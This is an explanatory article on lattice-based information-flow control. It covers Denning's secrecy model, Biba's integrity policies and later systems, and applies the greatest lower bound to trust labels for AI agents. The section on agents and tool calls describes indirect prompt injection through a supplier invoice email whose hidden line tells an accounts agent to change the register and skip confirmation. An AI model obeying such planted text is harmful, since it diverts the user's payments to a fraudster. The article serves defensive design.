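# Lattice models of information flow and the greatest lower bound as a limit on trust in derived data

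## Labels, orderings and how they combine

A lattice model of information flow is a set of rules for where data may travel in a computer system and how far anyone may rely on it. Each piece of data carries a label that records how secret or how trustworthy it is. The labels are ordered, and when a program combines two pieces of data, the order determines the result's label. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave the idea its mathematical form, mainly to protect secrets. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE study for the US Air Force, applied a similar approach to trust. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, programs in which a language model reads documents and then acts on what it has read. The central rule for trust, called the greatest lower bound, is that a result deserves no more trust than any of its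 sources.

### Why permission to open a file is not enough

Most computer systems protect a file with a list of the people who may open it. Denning objected that these lists control who can open the file but not where its contents can go afterwards. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) gives an example in which Tom owns a confidential file and lets Dick read it, but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick copies the contents into a new file. Because he created that file, he decides who may read it, so he can give Harry access to Tom's information without breaking any rule.

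Harry can get the copy even if Tom is right to trust Dick's loyalty. Suppose Harry writes a useful text editor with hidden code in it and gives it to Dick. While Dick uses the editor, the code makes the copy and gives Harry access to it.

Labels close this gap because they follow the contents. If Tom's file is secret, a program that has read it can write only to files at the level of secret or above. The copy is therefore secret too, and Harry cannot open it because his clearance covers only unclassified files. Sandhu points out that if Harry held the same clearance as Tom and Dick, the labels would allow the whole manoeuvre. This is because labels control only movement between levels.

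Permissions also fail to track whether data can be trusted. A fraudster without permission to change a company's supplier list can still email a clerk. If the clerk copies a bank account number from the email into the list, the number looks like every other entry, even though the list's permissions worked as intended.

### Confidentiality and integrity

A confidentiality label specifies who may learn the data, and an integrity label specifies how far people can rely on the data, given everything that influenced it. In Sandhu's payroll example, confidentiality means preventing employees from finding out the boss's salary, and integrity means preventing them from changing their own.

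Integrity in this sense does not guarantee truth. Biba compared it with the integrity of a person, which implies consistent behaviour by some standard, whether or not the standard is good. A high integrity label on a bank account number means that only certain people or programs could have affected it, but one of them may still have mistyped a digit. An email from a stranger has a low label even if the number in it is correct.

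### Orders, bounds and lattices

The simplest set of labels is a scale. A company might sort what its software reads into four levels of trust:

- 3: instructions from the user who is operating the software
- 2: the company's own records
- 1: messages from outsiders whose identity the company has verified
- 0: text that anyone at all could have written

Labels on a scale are easy to combine. A summary that draws on a company record (2) and an anonymous web page (0) gets the lower number, 0. Denning's four-level example was the military scale of unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. Combined data on that scale takes the higher level, because a report with one top secret paragraph is top secret.

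Many real distinctions do not fit on a scale. Suppose a company checks whether each incoming document has been signed by the sender, cleared by a virus scanner, and reviewed by a member of staff. A natural label is then the set of checks that the document has passed. A document with {signed, scanned} ranks above one with {signed}, but neither {signed} nor {reviewed} ranks above the other, since each includes a check the other lacks. Flume, an extension to Linux, uses labels of this type. Krohn and Tromer's *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System* explains that a running program can hold a given integrity tag only if every input to the program is endorsed with that tag.

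Mathematicians call such an arrangement a partial order. Writing a ≤ b for "a is at or below b", a partial order is a relation with three properties:

- a ≤ a, for every label a
- if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c
- if a ≤ b and b ≤ a, then a and b are the same label

Nothing in the definition requires that any two labels be comparable, which is why the order is only partial.

A lower bound of two labels is any label at or below both. The greatest lower bound, or meet (written ⊓), is the lower bound that is at or above all the others. The least upper bound, or join (written ⊔), is the lowest label at or above both. A lattice is a partial order in which every pair of labels has a meet and a join. On a scale, the meet is the minimum and the join is the maximum. For sets of checks, the meet contains the checks that both labels share, and the join contains every check in either label.

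A program multiplies prices from a list labelled {signed, reviewed} by quantities from a delivery note labelled {signed, scanned} to get a total. The total's label is the meet of the two, {signed}, which is lower than either source's label. "As trusted as the least trusted source" is therefore exact only when the labels form a single scale. With sets of checks, there may be no least trusted source, and the result can fall below all of them. The label {signed} on the total means that every source was signed, even though nobody has signed the total itself.

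The meet is the greatest of the lower bounds, so it keeps as much trust as possible without including a check that either document lacked. The empty set is also a lower bound of the two labels and would be a safe label for the total, but it would drop a check that both documents had passed.

If a partial order is not a lattice, two labels may have no greatest lower bound, and the rule then gives no label for data derived from both. An example from Sandhu, adapted here to trust, uses four checks A, B, C and D in a system that has only the labels {A}, {B}, {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}. When a program combines data from the two larger labels, {A} and {B} are both lower bounds, and neither is above the other. The system would have to choose one arbitrarily and drop the other check, even though both original labels include it. Adding the label {A, B} fixes this case, and Sandhu notes that adding enough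 labels will turn any partial order into a lattice. Denning's axioms exclude such gaps.

Each label is a set of checks, so n checks allow 2ⁿ labels, but few tend to be used. Sandhu cites a military lattice whose four secrecy levels and eight project categories allow 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels, of which 21 were needed in common practice.

### One label for secrecy, one for trust

Secrecy and trust vary independently. A payroll file is secret and reliable, a rumour on a public website is neither, and a tip from an anonymous informant may be secret but unreliable. Sandhu shows that when a single label represents both properties, the secrecy rules and the trust rules impose opposite restrictions, so a program can read and write only data at its own level.

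The usual solution is a pair of labels with a separate rule for each half. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, a design for AI agents that keep information from one request to the next, write c for confidentiality and i for integrity and combine two pairs like this:

(c₁, i₁) combined with (c₂, i₂) gives (c₁ ⊔ c₂, i₁ ⊓ i₂)

When an agent combines data, the result's secrecy level is the join (least upper bound) of the inputs' secrecy levels, and its trust level is the meet (greatest lower bound) of their trust levels. For example, merging a secret, trusted report with a public, untrusted web page produces a secret, untrusted result. Data may move to a destination only if the destination is cleared for the data's secrecy level and requires no more trust than the data has.

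The reason secrecy and integrity labels combine in opposite directions is easiest to see when the labels are lists of people. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a secrecy label can be the set of users allowed to read a document, and an integrity label the set of users who might have written to it. Suppose A, B and C are allowed to read one document, and B, C and D another. Only B and C are allowed to read a text that draws on both, because A and D each lack permission for one of the sources. If the same lists instead name possible writers, all four people could have contributed to the combined text, so anyone relying on it is relying on all four.

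### Two orders, and two meanings of "downgrading"

Some papers write the trust rule as a meet and others as a join. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, and place T below U, so the join of the two is U. Costa and colleagues do the same, and note in a footnote that they do not need meets.

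These papers agree with Girrens and Wang about every result but differ in what "up" means. Kolluri and colleagues use the flow order, in which data may move upwards. Untrusted is at the top because trusted data may safely go to places that expect untrusted data, while the reverse is dangerous. Girrens and Wang use the trust order, with the most trusted label at the top. For integrity, each order is the reverse of the other, so joins in one are meets in the other. Sandhu made the same point about Biba's model, noting that top and bottom are matters of convenience and that a system built for one direction can enforce the other once someone relabels the levels.

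From here on, higher means more trusted, combining data takes the meet of the trust labels, and results from papers that use the flow order are converted to match. The trust order here concerns integrity alone. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) also uses a trust ordering, but that ordering ranks whole pairs of secrecy and integrity labels by how much power a person or program holds, so it rises with both.

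In the research literature, downgrading the integrity of data means treating it as more trustworthy than the things that influenced it, although in ordinary speech downgrading a source means trusting it less. The flow order explains the technical usage. Permitted flows go up the order, while raising the integrity of data and releasing secrets both move information down it, so Cecchetti and colleagues use "downgrading" for both.

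Using three separate words avoids the problem. *Lowering* is the reduction in trust that results from taking a meet. *Endorsement* means deliberately raising a trust label above what the sources justify. For example, when a user of the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built vouches for an untrusted email, the system relabels it as trusted. *Declassification* means deliberately releasing secret data to a less restricted label.

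### Agents, tool calls and a supplier's invoice

A language model on its own produces only text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it request actions. Costa and colleagues describe the usual loop, in which the program sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, which are ordinary functions such as "read email" or "send payment". The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, a request to run one of these functions with particular inputs. The program runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back, until the model gives a final answer. The program can refuse a tool call, and labels can affect that decision.

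Prompt injection is an attack that plants instructions in the text a model reads, so that the model departs from its task. Girrens and Wang call it direct when the attacker types the instructions into the model's input, and indirect when the attacker hides them in an email, web page or file that the model will read later. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models are vulnerable because they draw no inherent line between data and instructions and only predict the next piece of text. The NCSC thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate such attacks.

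For example, a user instructs an agent in a company's accounts department to pay a supplier's latest invoice. The agent looks up the supplier's bank account in the company's register. It then opens the invoice, which arrived by email and gives a different account for payment. On the four-level scale above, the instruction has trust level 3, the register 2 and the email 0, since anyone could have sent the email.

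The email can do harm in two ways. It might contain an indirect prompt injection, such as a hidden line telling the agent to update the register and skip the usual confirmation. Or it might contain no instructions, only a fraudster's account number where an account number belongs. Girrens and Wang, who use a similar invoice example, stress that an agent can follow exactly the steps its user intended and still send the money to the attacker.

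A payment order based only on the instruction and the register has trust level 2, the lower of 3 and 2. If the email also influences the order, the level falls to 0. The agent can hardly avoid reading the invoice, because the amount due appears nowhere else. The invoice may be genuine, since suppliers do change banks, but its label is 0 either way because the label depends only on who could have written the email.

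## Denning's lattice model

The payment order in the invoice example got its label from a fixed rule for combining labels. Denning's 1976 paper derives such a rule from a few assumptions about how information moves through a computer. Her subject was secrecy, so her labels run from public at the bottom to most secret at the top, and data may move up but never down.

Denning wanted a system whose security someone could check. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had recently shown that no general procedure can decide whether a system that relies on access permissions alone will leak a permission to a program that should not have it. She looked for restrictions that would make the question simple to answer.

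### The five parts of the model

The model consists of:

- objects, which hold information, such as files and program variables (users count as objects too)
- processes, the running programs that cause every flow of information
- labels, which Denning calls security classes
- a combining operator, ⊕, which gives the label of any result computed from data with two given labels
- a flow relation, →, where A → B means that data labelled A may flow into an object labelled B

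One of Denning's examples is a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. Each object's label is a set of record types, and data may flow from one object to another only if the second object's label includes every type in the first's. A medical record may go into a file labelled {medical, financial} but not into one labelled {financial}. A report that draws on a medical and a financial record has the label {medical, financial}.

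The combining operator does not depend on what the computation does. An average of a thousand salaries gets the same label as the full list, although it reveals far less about any one person. Denning thought this was no real loss, because suitable processes can reproduce the effect of an operator that varies by function.

In Denning's definition, information flows from one object to another whenever the contents of the first affect the contents of the second. Copying is the simplest case. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that the flow relation forbids. This covers only information that passes through stored objects, so it leaves out covert channels, such as a program that signals a secret by slowing the whole machine down.

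### Four assumptions

Denning argued, mostly on grounds of consistency, that a policy that permits some flow should also permit every flow that follows from it. Otherwise, a programmer could disguise a forbidden operation as a series of permitted ones.

Denning assumes that the flow relation is a partial order. Data may flow from any label to itself, because the statement "a := a" changes nothing. The relation is transitive because, if data may flow from a to b and from b to c, the program "b := a; c := b" gets around any ban on the direct copy "c := a". If data may flow both ways between two labels, the labels impose the same restrictions, so one of them is redundant.

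Of these properties, transitivity is the one a real policy might break. Sandhu describes a sanitising program that removes sensitive details from secret data. Secret data may go to the program and the program's output may go to the public, but secret data may not go to the public directly. Such a program performs a kind of declassification, and designers usually treat it as an exception outside the lattice. Because transitivity holds everywhere else, a sequence of permitted operations never adds up to a forbidden flow, so a system can check one operation at a time.

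Assuming a finite number of labels is not a restriction in practice, and the number of files and variables can still grow without limit. Assuming a lowest label, L, whose data may flow anywhere, is not much of a restriction either. Constants have label L. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, point out that a reader learns nothing about any other object from seeing the number 99 in the text of a program. If 99 is also the value of a secret, the policy must restrict flows from the secret rather than uses of the number.

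The fourth assumption is that the combining operator gives the join, or least upper bound. The result's label has to be an upper bound. It would be inconsistent to allow "c := a + b" but forbid "c := a", since anyone can run the addition with b set to 0. For the "least" part, Denning considers a program in which c1, c2 and c all have the same label:

```
c1 := a
c2 := b
c := c1 * c2
```

If a and b may each flow to label C, the policy permits every line, and c ends up with information from both. So whenever A → C and B → C, the combination of A and B must also be allowed to flow to C.

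This assumption requires a label for every possible combination. Sandhu notes that a policy of completely isolated labels, with no flows between them, has no such labels. If labels are fixed, the assumption also rules out a policy under which a consultant may read the files of either of two competing banks but not both, because permission to receive each bank's data implies permission to receive the two together. In lecture slides from 1993, Sandhu considers finiteness and the partial order better justified than the lowest label and the join, and concludes that in practice a system may have a partial order that is not a lattice.

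### Turning a policy into a lattice

*On the Derivation of Lattice Structured Information Flow Policies* (Denning, Denning and Graham, 1976) gives a general method for adding the labels that a policy lacks. It works for any policy with finitely many labels and a reflexive, transitive flow relation, and it preserves exactly the flows between the original labels.

The method replaces each label x with the set of all labels that may flow into x, including x itself. Then x may flow to y exactly when x's set is a subset of y's. If x may flow to y, then by transitivity every label that may flow into x may also flow into y, so x's set is a subset of y's. Conversely, if x's set is a subset of y's, then y's set contains x, so x may flow to y.

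Some pairs of sets may still lack a join, the least set that contains both. Denning and colleagues add the empty set and the set of all labels. Then, for each pair without a join, they add the intersection of all the sets that contain both. The process must stop because a finite collection of labels has finitely many subsets.

The worked example has ten labels, numbered 0 to 9. Data may flow in a circle among 5, 6 and 7, so the method merges them into one label. Labels 0 and 1 may both flow to 3 and to 4, which leaves the same gap as in the example of the four checks. The method fills it by adding the set {0, 1}. The whole conversion adds only four sets.

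Denning and colleagues concluded that requiring a policy to form a lattice loses no generality. This holds for transitive policies, but Sandhu's sanitiser policy is not transitive, so the conversion to a lattice, which depends on transitivity, cannot represent it.

Logrippo (2025), in *Security theory for data flow and access control*, argues that converting a flow policy to a lattice is unnecessary and sometimes harmful. In one of his examples, a company has two analysis centres that must not see each other's results. A lattice must include a label for data from both centres, and he interprets this as creating a party that may know both sets of results, against the company's policy. He also points out that the added labels need recomputing whenever a network changes, which can happen many times a second in networks of vehicles, and that two organisations that merge need new labels even if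 each already had a lattice.

The conflict with policy is not very serious, because Denning allowed the highest and lowest labels to have no objects, and an added join can also stay empty, so that nobody has clearance for the combined results. The complaint about upkeep is stronger, since Denning and colleagues expected most systems to need the conversion only once. Logrippo's alternative uses the same sets without filling the gaps, and permits a transfer if the sender's set lies inside the receiver's. This rule is enough to control transfers between known parties, but a system that must label each newly computed value still needs a way to combine labels. Logrippo accepts that particular applications may need unique joins and meets.

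### The greatest lower bound of several destinations

Any two labels also have a greatest lower bound, or meet, which Denning's model derives from its assumptions. For any labels A and B, the set of labels that may flow to both is finite and contains at least L, so its members have a join. Since each member may flow to A, the join may too, and the same holds for B. The join is therefore a lower bound of A and B, and it is the greatest because every other lower bound may flow to it.

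She used the meet to combine destinations. A value may flow to objects b1 through bn exactly when it may flow to the meet of their labels:

A → B1 and A → B2 and … and A → Bn is equivalent to A → B1 ⊓ B2 ⊓ … ⊓ Bn

Suppose a program writes the same value to a billing file labelled {medical, financial} and a court file labelled {medical, criminal}. The meet of the two labels is {medical}, so a value from a medical record may go to both files. A value that also depends on a bank statement may not, because the court file's label does not include financial.

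A single test can then cover all sources and destinations. In two early systems, one built at Case Western Reserve University and one at MITRE, each process has a label. A process may read only objects whose labels can flow to its label, and write only to objects to which its label can flow. The join of the labels of everything it reads may therefore flow to the meet of the labels of everything it writes. This rule is easy to enforce because it doesn't require examining the program, but Denning and Denning note that every input must be allowed to flow to every output, even if an output depends on only one input.

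Denning's model does not limit trust in derived data, and using a meet to do so goes further than her paper. When labels are ordered by trust, her join of sources becomes a meet of trust labels, and her meet of destinations becomes a join. For example, data sent to two destinations that require trust levels 1 and 2 must have at least level 2.

### Explicit and implicit flows

An explicit flow occurs when a statement transfers data, or something computed from it, into an object. The assignment "b := a" causes one from a to b. An implicit flow occurs when the value of one object decides whether a statement that changes another object runs. Denning and Denning give this example, in which x is either 0 or 1:

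```
y := 1
if x = 0 then y := 0
```

At the end y equals x, although no statement copies x. When x is 1, the second assignment does not run, but anyone who knows the program can tell that x is 1 because y is still 1. A monitor that tracked just the assignments as they ran would record only a constant being written to y.

Writing to an array can reveal the index as well as the value written. If an array contains only zeros and a program sets element i to 1, a reader can find i by looking for the 1. Denning and Denning therefore treat the index as one of the sources that flow into the array.

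In the early 1970s at Cambridge, J. S. Fenton proposed handling implicit flows by giving a label to the program counter, the part of a computer that tracks the next instruction. When his Data Mark Machine, an abstract computer, enters a branch, it raises this label to the join of the current label and the condition's label. It restores the old label when it leaves the branch. The machine allows an assignment only if the join of its sources' labels and the program-counter label may flow to the destination's label. In the example, the program-counter label inside the branch is at least x's label, so the machine blocks the assignment if y is less secret than x.

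The technique is still in use. *Filament* (2026), a system for checking Rust programs, includes an example that compares Alice's and Bob's confidential calendars. The program-counter label is AB inside the branch that depends on both people's availability. That branch changes the variable "count", so the compiler rejects the program if the programmer gives "count" only Alice's label, A.

### Checking a program before it runs

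Denning also proposed certification, in which a compiler checks all the flows in a program before anyone runs it. The programmer declares a fixed label for every variable. Take the statement

```
if c then begin a := 0; b := 1 end
```

where the variables a, b and c have the labels A, B and C. The compiler proceeds as follows:

1. For "a := 0", it checks that L may flow to A, which is always true, and records A as the label of the statement.
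2. For "b := 1", it does the same and records B.
3. For the two statements together, it records the meet, A ⊓ B.
4. For the whole conditional, it checks that C → A ⊓ B.

On the military scale, suppose c is confidential, a is secret and b is unclassified. The meet of secret and unclassified is unclassified, and confidential data may not flow to that level, so the compiler rejects the program. The rejection is correct because, if b started at 0, anyone who later reads 1 in b learns that c was true. Changing b's label to confidential raises the meet to confidential, and the compiler accepts the program.

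The compiler combines the labels of all the destinations in a branch into a single label, their meet, and combines the labels of sources into their join. Denning and Denning illustrate this with a program that reads a public yes-or-no flag and a confidential number on each pass through a loop. When the flag is yes, the program adds the number to a confidential total and adds 1 to a public count. The compiler verifies that the flag's label may flow to the meet of the total's and the count's labels, which is public. If the flag were confidential, the check would fail, because the public count would reveal how many flags were yes.

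Checking a program before it runs also prevents a leak that run-time checks can cause. A program with access to a secret number x can attempt x forbidden operations, and its owner can then learn x by counting the entries in the error log.

The check is stricter than security requires. Denning and Denning give the example "if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z". The assignment can never run, but the compiler still rejects the program if the policy forbids flows from z to y. No compiler could be exact in every case, because that would require deciding whether an arbitrary computation ever finishes, which is impossible. The compiler therefore checks the flows that a program specifies, whether or not they can occur.

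Run-time errors can still leak information past the check. In another of Denning and Denning's examples, a loop keeps adding a confidential number x to a running sum and writes the number of passes to a public file. Eventually the sum exceeds the largest value the machine can store, and the program stops. Dividing that largest value by the last number in the file gives an estimate of x. They propose disabling such interruptions unless the programmer has stated what should happen, so that the compiler can check the resulting flow. The method does not cover leaks through running time, power consumption or electromagnetic radiation.

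Denning and Denning argued by induction that their compiler certifies only secure programs, but Hunt, Sands and Stucki observe in *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (2022) that the original work had no formal definition of information flow. Volpano, Smith and Irvine supplied a definition and a proof in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (1996). They showed that programs that pass a version of the check have a form of noninterference. If such a program finishes, the final value of any variable v does not depend on the starting values of variables whose labels may not flow to v's label.

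The proof by Volpano and colleagues needs only a partial order, which supports Logrippo's view that security itself does not depend on a lattice. They explain that a lattice gives a compiler a simple way to enforce the conditions as it works through the text of a program. They also allow integrity and secrecy labels in the same lattice.

### Labels that change while a program runs

Certification relies on static labels, which stay fixed and so are awkward for general-purpose routines. A sorting routine has to accept secret data, so its inputs need the highest label, and its output then gets the highest label too, even when someone sorts a public list. Denning and Denning avoid this for routines that compute their outputs only from their inputs and constants. For these routines, the compiler ignores the routine's own labels and checks that the join of the caller's input labels may flow to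 the meet of the caller's output labels.

Dynamic labels offer more flexibility, because an object's label changes with its contents. On each assignment, the system gives the destination the join of the program-counter label and the sources' labels. But users cannot have dynamic labels because, as Denning remarks, an unclassified user could otherwise gain a higher clearance just by reading top secret data.

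Dynamic labels also miss some implicit flows, as a short program by Fenton demonstrates. Suppose a is a secret, true or false, with a high label H:

```
b := c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

The table shows the values of b and c after each line, with their labels in brackets.

| Line | When a is true | When a is false |
|---|---|---|
| b := c := false | b = false (L), c = false (L) | b = false (L), c = false (L) |
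| if not a then c := true | c = false (L), assignment skipped | c = true (H) |
| if not c then b := true | b = true (L) | b = false (L), assignment skipped |

In both cases b ends equal to a and has the lowest label, so anyone may read the secret. The failure occurs when a is true. The value of c then depends on a, because c stays false only when a is true. But c keeps its low label, since the assignment that would have raised that label never ran, so the last line tests c as if it were public.

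With static labels, the program does not leak. If c has a fixed low label, the machine blocks "c := true" when a is false. As long as it does so silently and continues running, c is false whatever the value of a, and b always ends up true. If c has a fixed high label, the last line can change b only if b also has a high label. Fenton proved that, under static labels, a machine never needs to check assignments that do not run.

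Denning found the same gap in systems that never lower a label. Two processes can run the program's two tests one after the other, and the second starts with no record of the first one's label. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports the same gap in CaMeL, a system for protecting AI agents.

Fenton's own repair, which Gat and Saal also proposed, has the machine restore an object's earlier label and value at the end of any branch that raised its label. Here c would go back to false, and b would always end up true. Denning preferred to have the compiler find every object that a branch might change and insert an instruction at the end of the branch to raise those objects' labels, whether or not the assignments ran. Both c and b then end with the label H for either value of a, and the program can still use their values.

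Changing a file's label can itself reveal a secret. If the label rises above a user's clearance, the file disappears from that user's view. If a certain file has been chosen in advance to stand for 0, a program can send the user a 0 by making that file disappear.

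## The greatest lower bound as a limit on trust

Denning's rules stop secrets from reaching people without clearance, whereas Biba wanted to stop bad data and programs from damaging good ones. Biba's MITRE report gives the example of a database of transport routes. Many routine programs read it, and a few logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency. Everyone should be able to read the database but almost nobody should be able to change it, and a single secrecy label cannot express both requirements.

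A hostile program can sabotage the routes directly, by overwriting them, or indirectly, by planting false data or a faulty subroutine that a trusted program later uses. In the indirect case, the trusted program does the damage. Biba compared the direct method to a knife attack and the indirect one to poison hidden in food. Write permissions can stop a direct attack, but stopping an indirect one requires knowing, at every access, where information came from and how it got there. Biba's solution was to summarize that history in a single label.

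### The low-water mark policy

Biba gives every running program and every file a level. A file's level reflects how much harm sabotaging it could do, and a program's level depends on how trustworthy its user is. His function "min" returns the greatest lower bound, or meet, of a set of levels.

In the low-water mark policy, files keep their levels and programs can lose theirs. If i(p) is the level of program p and i(f) the level of file f, the rules are:

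- Reading: p may read any file f, and its level then becomes i(p) ⊓ i(f).
- Modifying: p may modify f only if i(f) ≤ i(p).
- Invoking: p may request a service from another program q only if i(q) ≤ i(p).

Biba treats invoking another program as a kind of modification because the request changes what that program does. Without the rule on invoking, a program that had read bad data could get a more trusted program to do damage that it could not do itself.

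The following chain uses the accounts department's four-level scale, where 3 is the user's instructions and 0 is text that anyone could have written.

| Program | Starting level | Reads | New level | Tries to write to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | a verified customer's order (1) | 1 | a note (1): succeeds |
| B | 2 | the note (1) and a public web page (0) | 0 | a summary (0): succeeds |
| C | 3 | the summary (0) | 0 | the supplier register (2): fails |

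Program C never opened the web page and may have no record that the page exists, but the summary's label is enough to keep the page's contents out of the register.

### Why no chain of reads and writes raises data

Biba proved that data passed along a chain of programs, however long, never ends up at a higher integrity level than the file it came from. If program p₁ reads file f₁ and then modifies f₂, program p₂ reads f₂ and then modifies f₃, and so on until pₙ modifies fₙ₊₁, then i(fₙ₊₁) ≤ i(f₁).

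To prove this, take any step k of the chain:

1. When pₖ reads fₖ, its level becomes a meet that includes i(fₖ), so the new level is at or below i(fₖ).
2. Any further reads can only lower pₖ's level.
3. The system lets pₖ modify fₖ₊₁ only if i(fₖ₊₁) is at or below pₖ's level at that moment. So i(fₖ₊₁) ≤ i(fₖ).
4. This holds at every step, and ≤ is transitive, so i(fₙ₊₁) ≤ i(f₁).

The proof assumes that the system checks every access and completes each one before starting the next. As in the early systems with one label per process, nobody has to examine the programs' code, but a program that reads less trusted data loses trust even if it ignores that data.

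The meet also includes the program's own starting level because, as Purdue University's lecture slides on Biba's report, *Integrity*, explain, a program can corrupt data without reading anything, although it cannot leak a secret it has not read. Integrity therefore always requires some trust in programs, and someone has to justify that trust. Biba's theorem takes the assigned levels as given, and Biba acknowledged that such policies do little against accidental errors by a program with a high level.

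### Order, repetition and copying

The meet suits this job because of four algebraic properties:

- a ⊓ b = b ⊓ a (it is commutative)
- (a ⊓ b) ⊓ c = a ⊓ (b ⊓ c) (it is associative)
- a ⊓ a = a (it is idempotent)
- if a ≤ b, then a ⊓ c ≤ b ⊓ c (it is monotone)

The meet is commutative and associative, so a result's label depends on which sources went into it, regardless of their order or grouping. A summary of five summaries gets the same label as a summary written directly from the originals, provided the programs involved have high enough levels themselves. The meet is also idempotent, so reading a file twice, or reading ten copies of it, has the same effect as reading it once. Because the meet is monotone, replacing a source with a less trusted one can never raise the result's label. The system can therefore keep one current label for each program instead of a list of everything the program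 has read.

An average is not stable in this way, because pairwise averaging depends on the order of the inputs. Averaging levels 0 and 2 gives 1, and averaging that with another 2 gives 1.5, but averaging the two 2s first and then including the 0 gives 1. An attacker could also hide an email at level 0 among nine company records at level 2, which would raise the average to 1.8. The meet is 0 in all these cases.

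Agreement among sources also does not raise the meet. If ten strangers independently report the same fact, the combined report has level 0, just like a report from one stranger. People often have good reason to trust ten witnesses more than one, but a system must raise the label by endorsement before it can act on their agreement.

Biba's levels, like the sets of checks, do not form a single scale. Each has a class (confidential, secret or top secret) and a set of compartments for areas such as logistics, simulation and budget control. One level is at or below another if its class is no higher and the other level includes all its compartments. Suppose a program at (top secret, {logistics, budget}) reads a file at (secret, {logistics, simulation}). The meet takes the lower class and the compartments that both have:

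(top secret, {logistics, budget}) ⊓ (secret, {logistics, simulation}) = (secret, {logistics})

The result is below both inputs. The program can still modify secret logistics files, but it can no longer modify any budget file, because the file it read was not trusted for budget work. The program also does not gain the simulation compartment, because it did not have that compartment before the read.

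With three classes and n compartments, a program's level can fall at most n + 2 times before it reaches the bottom, and the policy has no rule that raises it again.

### Biba's other policies

Biba also considered four other ways to use the same levels. They differ in what a program may read, what it may modify and whether any labels change.

| Policy | A program may read | A program may modify | Protection |
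|---|---|---|---|
| Low-water mark | any file, but its level falls to the meet | files at or below its current level | against direct and indirect sabotage |
| Low-water mark for objects | any file, but its level falls to the meet | any file, but the file's level falls to the meet | none for the file, but the damage shows in its label |
| Audit | any file | any file | none, only a record of possible corruption |
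| Ring | any file | files at or below its fixed level | against direct sabotage only |
| Strict integrity | files at or above its fixed level | files at or below its fixed level | against direct and indirect sabotage |

Under the low-water mark policy for objects, a program that has read a fraudulent email at level 0 can still write to the supplier register at level 2, which lowers the register to level 0. No data has moved to a higher level, so the Purdue slides list this policy among those that block any path from low to high. But the register now contains the fraudster's account number. Biba judged that the policy makes improper changes apparent but does not prevent them.

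The disagreement comes from two meanings of a file's label, which the Purdue slides call importance and quality. A fixed label shows importance, or how much trust a program needs before it may change the file, while a label that falls shows quality, or how far anyone should rely on the current contents. A quality label can still protect later steps, because a payment program that requires level 2 can reject the damaged register. The company would then have to restore the register from a clean copy before it could pay anyone.

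Falling file labels also spread. Every program that reads the damaged register drops to 0, and so does every file those programs then modify. Biba warned that careless behaviour would eventually leave every program and file at the lowest level of anything accessed. This drift, known as label creep, also affects AI agents. Once everything is at 0, the labels are still correct upper limits on trust, but they no longer help anyone decide what to rely on.

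The audit policy applies the same calculation to a separate "current corruption level" and does not restrict access. A file's corruption level is the lowest level of any information that could have been used to change it. Biba noted that tracing a program's computations in detail could make this estimate more precise. He thought auditing might help users who mostly trusted each other, but considered it useless for prevention because the warning comes after the damage is done.

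The ring policy fixes all levels and restricts only writing and invoking. A program at level 2 may read the fraudulent email and copy the account number into the register, which keeps its label of 2. The label therefore limits who can write to the register but not what can influence its contents. As the Purdue slides note, the policy relies on programs to handle any input correctly.

Strict integrity needs no meet, because it permits p to read f exactly when i(p) ≤ i(f). This condition is equivalent to i(p) ⊓ i(f) = i(p), so the permitted reads are those that would leave the program's level unchanged under the low-water mark. The theorem follows because i(fₖ₊₁) ≤ i(pₖ) ≤ i(fₖ) at every step.

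Biba recommended strict integrity over the low-water mark. He argued that it gave the greatest practicable protection and was relatively easy to understand, and that programs with changing levels would be undesirable in practice. Strict integrity makes recovery simple, because a program whose read fails keeps its level and can carry on. But it also means that a payment program at level 2 can never open an invoice at level 0. Stony Brook University's *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, a page about a later Linux system, objects that strict integrity forces people to choose each program's level in advance and blocks some safe operations.

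### Programs that lock themselves out

Biba's main objection to the low-water mark was that each read can shrink the set of files a program may modify. A program can lose access to files it needs to finish its work, and the only way to recover is to restart it, which does not always help. If the accounts agent reads the invoice, its level falls to 0 and it cannot write a payment order that requires level 2. Restarting the agent returns it to level 3, but it no longer has the amount due, and reading the invoice again takes it back to 0.

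The loss can also come halfway through a task. *Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems* (Sze, Mital and Sekar, 2014) calls this self-revocation. A program opens a file for writing, reads something less trusted and can then no longer write to the file. Most programs can cope when the system refuses to open a file, but few are written to handle a failed write to a file that is already open. The others may crash or leave the file half written.

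Microsoft decided against the low-water mark for Windows Vista partly for this reason. Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* explains that closing a program's open files when its level falls would significantly affect how the program behaves. Leaving them open is dangerous because other programs at the lower level might take control of the program and use its access to the more trusted files.

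Windows instead prevents programs from modifying anything above their own level but by default lets them read anything below it, which is close to Biba's ring policy. Microsoft assumes that programs handling untrusted data either run at a low level or check the data first, but Windows does not enforce this. Windows does take a meet when a program starts, giving the new process the lower of its parent's level and the program file's level, according to Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design*. If a user at a medium-level command prompt starts a calculator whose program file has a low label, the calculator runs at the low level.

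### LOMAC

In the early 2000s, Tim Fraser of NAI Labs tried to make the low-water mark practical on ordinary Linux computers. His system, LOMAC, has two levels (Fraser 2001). System programs, libraries and configuration files are high, while users' own files, downloads and all network connections are low. Files keep their levels. A new process starts at its parent's level and falls to low as soon as it reads anything low, so a web server loses its high level when its first message arrives from the network. LOMAC cannot detect whether the message has compromised the server, so it treats every such server as potentially compromised.

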